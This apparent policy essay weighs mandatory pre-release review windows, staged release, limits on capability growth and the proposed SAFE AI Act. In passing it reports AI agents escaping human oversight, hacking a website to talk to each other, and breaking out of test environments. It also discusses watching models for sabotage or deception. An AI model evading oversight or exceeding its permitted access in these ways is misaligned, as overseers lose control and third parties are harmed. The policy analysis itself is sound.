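Chinese developers also face checks before release. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, Carvao (2026) presents pre-release review as a Chinese practice that the United States has now adopted. China has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023. The assessments focus heavily on content the government forbids, so they don't show that China would delay a model because it was good at hacking.

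Domestic competition is a stronger argument against voluntary waits than against legally required ones. A company that waits alone may lose customers, but a legal requirement delays every company and so leaves them in roughly the same order, provided their reviews take about equally long. If several companies file at once, the one reviewed last can lose a lead of several weeks through bad luck.

Delay can also hurt the people who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, credits Claude Mythos Preview with finding thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. While defenders wait for such a model, attackers may find the same flaws by other means. The usual reply is to give defenders the model first. This works well for a browser maker, but a hospital with a two-person IT department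 is unlikely to get early access.

OpenAI has long held that gradual release is a safety measure. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that successive releases let people and institutions adapt to AI gradually, and let developers learn from mistakes while the stakes are lower. Users do find problems that testers miss. But a 30-day window delays each release without making it a bigger step, unless developers respond by combining several releases into one. Learning from mistakes also requires that they be survivable, which the review is supposed to check.

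David Sacks argued against a low compute threshold because it would burden newcomers. Most serious proposals exempt small companies. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would set the threshold at $100 million a year in training spending.

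These thresholds protect university labs but not a well-funded company with its first frontier model. A developer that spends $1 billion a year spends about $82 million in 30 days. An established rival can cover that from sales of its older models, but a newcomer has none to sell. Exempting newcomers would be a poor answer, since a regulator knows least about a company it has never reviewed. Moving first-time filers to the front of the queue would help them without skipping the review.

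### The case for waiting

The best reason to wait is that some harms are irreversible. Nobody can recall downloaded weights or undo an epidemic, whereas a company can make up for lost sales. In the formula, the best window grows slowly as the harm gets larger, which suggests that critics are wrong to say anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can use this argument to justify any delay. When λ is 0.1, making the harm a thousand times larger adds only 69 days, because by then reviewers have found nearly everything they are going to find. An indefinite hold needs a different justification, such as evidence that the tests don't work.

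In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent evaluations. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition cited models that escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and asked for more examination before both internal and external deployment. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. According to a Reuters report that Irwin quotes, OpenAI officials knew about the hack weeks before the public did.

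Opponents can fairly answer that people recovered from these incidents. A waiting period before release might not have prevented them, as Apollo Research argued about the hack of Hugging Face. The incidents are therefore better evidence for reviewing internal use than for lengthening the wait before a public launch.

Waiting also gives others time to prepare. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. A month is long enough to fix a browser and send out the update, but far too short to replace old software in a power station or stockpile protective equipment, both of which Anthropic recommends. For these, a government would need a warning when training starts, or much slower AI development overall.

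A shared waiting period may also let companies wait when they would like to but can't afford to do so alone. Suppose Tamarack, the invented developer, and its one rival each value the added safety from either company's wait at 2. A company that waits loses 1 in delayed sales. If it waits alone, it also loses 4 as customers move to the other company.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
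| Tamarack waits | 3 each | Tamarack −3, rival 6 |
| Tamarack releases at once | Tamarack 6, rival −3 | 0 each |

Tamarack does better by releasing at once whatever its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. So they end up with 0 each, although both would prefer 3. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and a rule that binds both companies solves it.

Many people in the industry seem to see their situation this way. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to the AI Futures Project. Amodei is more hopeful about competition. He argues that companies copy each other's responsible practices when these help attract staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". This may work for practices that are easy to adopt, but Anthropic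 adopted a 14-day wait on its own while proposing 60 to 90 days for everyone, which suggests that it doesn't expect a better reputation to make up for the disadvantage of the longer wait.

A skeptic would say that companies always like rules that limit competition. A delay agreed among companies protects the leader from a fast follower, and it resembles the collusion that antitrust law forbids. This is a good reason for Congress to set the wait and for a regulator to enforce it. However, an American law can't bind developers abroad.

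### Review while the model is in training

A regulator can keep much of the benefit of a window at less cost by starting the review early. Suppose reviewers start work *s* days before the model is finished, when their testing delays nobody, and their findings still apply to the finished version. The best window then becomes

(1/λ) × ln(λqH/d) − s

With 20 days of early review, the developer in the first example waits 10 days instead of 30, with the same protection. If only half of the early work carries over because the model keeps changing, the developer waits 20 days.

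Early review works best when the reviewers are already inside the company, know its tools, and don't have to negotiate access for each model. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have this kind of access, but a company can withdraw it at any time, so legislators who want to rely on it would have to require it by law.

ARI proposes a permanent government team modeled on the Federal Reserve, which keeps examiners assigned to the largest banks. The examiners would check whether each developer follows its own safety framework and whether the framework meets federal standards. Separate teams would test the models. Both kinds of work would cover internal deployment as well as release. Private verifiers could take over some of the work later, but the government would always do some itself to keep the skills needed to check them.

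The developer would also file a confidential report each quarter on how far it had automated its AI research, and report any material change within four business days. These reports are a useful addition to a window because a regulator that gets a notice only when a model is ready will find out late if research suddenly speeds up.

In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force during a fast-tracked hearing, but it would lapse if the court took too long.

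ARI's plan also includes a default-hold. If a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment stops until they resolve the dispute. This would give the developer a strong reason to settle quickly, but an examiner who was merely uncertain could impose a long delay, so the plan would need a deadline for resolving disputes.

Bank supervisors can find a problem and still not get it fixed in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had seen some of the weaknesses but hadn't made sure the bank fixed them quickly enough. Examiners who spend years with one company may also come to see things its way. Moving them between companies would help, and so would a deadline to object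 or explain in writing why they hadn't.

### Staged release

Another way to reduce the downside of waiting is to let some people use the model before others, as in OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the partner stage of the federal review. This improves both sides of the trade-off, since early users get some of the model's value while defenders use it to repair their systems.

Suppose the early users provide half the model's value, so the daily cost of delay to everyone else falls from 1 to 0.5. Suppose also their repairs remove another 5% of the remaining expected harm each day, which adds 0.05 to λ. With *qH* at 200, the best wait for the general public is 27 days, slightly shorter than before, but the expected loss falls from 40 to 17.

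This assumes that the early users do no harm and keep the model secure. Limiting their number helps if the danger grows with use, as it does with bad advice or faulty code. It helps much less if one malicious user could cause a disaster. In that case, vetting users matters more than limiting their number. Letting any organization that meets published criteria apply would reduce favoritism.

Staged release doesn't limit the model's use inside the company. If the main worry is AI that speeds up AI research, the users to limit are the developer's own staff, who normally get the model first.

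### Direct limits on growth

A window delays every model it covers by the same number of days, however much better the model is than the last one. A limit on capability growth makes the delay proportional to the improvement. Under a limit of 10 points a year on an agreed index, a developer whose new model gains 5 points must leave at least six months between it and the previous one. A gain of 1 point requires about five weeks.

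The AI Futures Project describes several ways for a government to slow development directly. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A milder version would reserve perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable.

The group would make companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share, so that auditors don't have to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company could still use that share to improve its models, but its competitors would get the same improvements for free. However, companies may keep their best methods out of published work, so the safety research may not apply to their most advanced models.

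A company could also allow only older models to work on AI research, with a lag of perhaps nine months after training. This applies the idea behind Anthropic's 14-day wait, but for about 20 times as long. If a new generation arrives every three months and makes researchers 1.25 times as fast as the last, the lag keeps them three generations behind, so they work at about half the speed they could. The public would normally get a new model before the company's researchers could use it to develop the next one. Testers and ordinary users would then have months to notice sabotage or deception before the model could influence its successor.

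People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research have less reason to oppose this lag than other limits, because on their view it would barely slow research. As with the 14-day wait, it is hard to decide which uses of a model count. For example, an engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training software is arguably doing AI research.

In the long run, the group would prefer to limit risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. The group's example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which it calls enormously high compared with aviation standards. If three companies operated at that limit for 17 months, the total chance of existential catastrophe would be about 40%.

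Unlike a fixed wait, a risk limit would reward a company for choosing a safer design. But it depends on judgments that nobody can check, and companies would press the assessors to be optimistic. The AI Futures Project concedes that a risk limit would also be the easiest option for a hostile government to misuse, since an official can bias an estimate of risk more easily than a count of chips.

Under any of these limits, companies can store up ideas, generate training data and build more data centers while they wait, then use everything at once when the limit ends. A six-month pause may therefore delay the frontier by less than six months. Limits that loosen gradually would reduce this sudden jump in progress.

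### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act combines several of these designs. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19, 2026. On December 2, according to Targeted News Service, they released a discussion draft, a version that sponsors circulate for comment before they formally introduce a bill.

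The sponsors describe their aims in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs objects that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy wants developers to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and let states adopt stronger protections.

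Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three major bills and describe its main powers:

- Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment.
- Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- CAISI could make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development.
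- CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".
- Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

The embedded evaluators would make early review possible, which would reduce delay. They are also the clearest difference from the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, which leave testing to independent verification organizations. A government team answers to the public and doesn't depend on the developer for business. But the government would have to recruit that team, at salaries that compete with those at the companies it would examine.

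How much the bill slows developers would depend heavily on the deadline for testing before internal deployment. If evaluators finish most of their work during training, a developer may barely notice the wait. If they start only when the model is ready and have no deadline, the requirement holds up research as well as sales by default, and the losses add up with every new model.

The power over growth goes further than anything in the other two bills. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs, such as the computing power a company spends on research, would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities. But it would miss gains from better algorithms, so CAISI would probably need both kinds. Developers will object that this gives one small agency control over the pace of an industry. The objection has some merit, because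 Congress would be letting CAISI choose the most important number in the law.

Liability complements these powers by making a developer pay for some of the harm it risks causing. A company that expects to pay has a reason to wait longer voluntarily, even if the regulator has missed something. This works for a hacked website but poorly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

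The bill's main weakness is its delayed start. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. At 14 points a year, the frontier would rise another 21 points in that time. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, most of its rules would begin around the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, so by their estimates the rules could take effect after the development they are most needed for.

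One argument for the 18 months is that a regulator needs time to hire testers and write standards. The EPA's backlog after 2016 shows what can happen when a law requires reviews that an agency can't carry out. But some parts of the bill need less preparation than others. Companies could start filing notices within weeks, and a few evaluators could start working inside each of the largest developers long before the standards are final. The evaluators could record how long it takes to find serious flaws, which is what Congress would most need to know to choose the length of a window.
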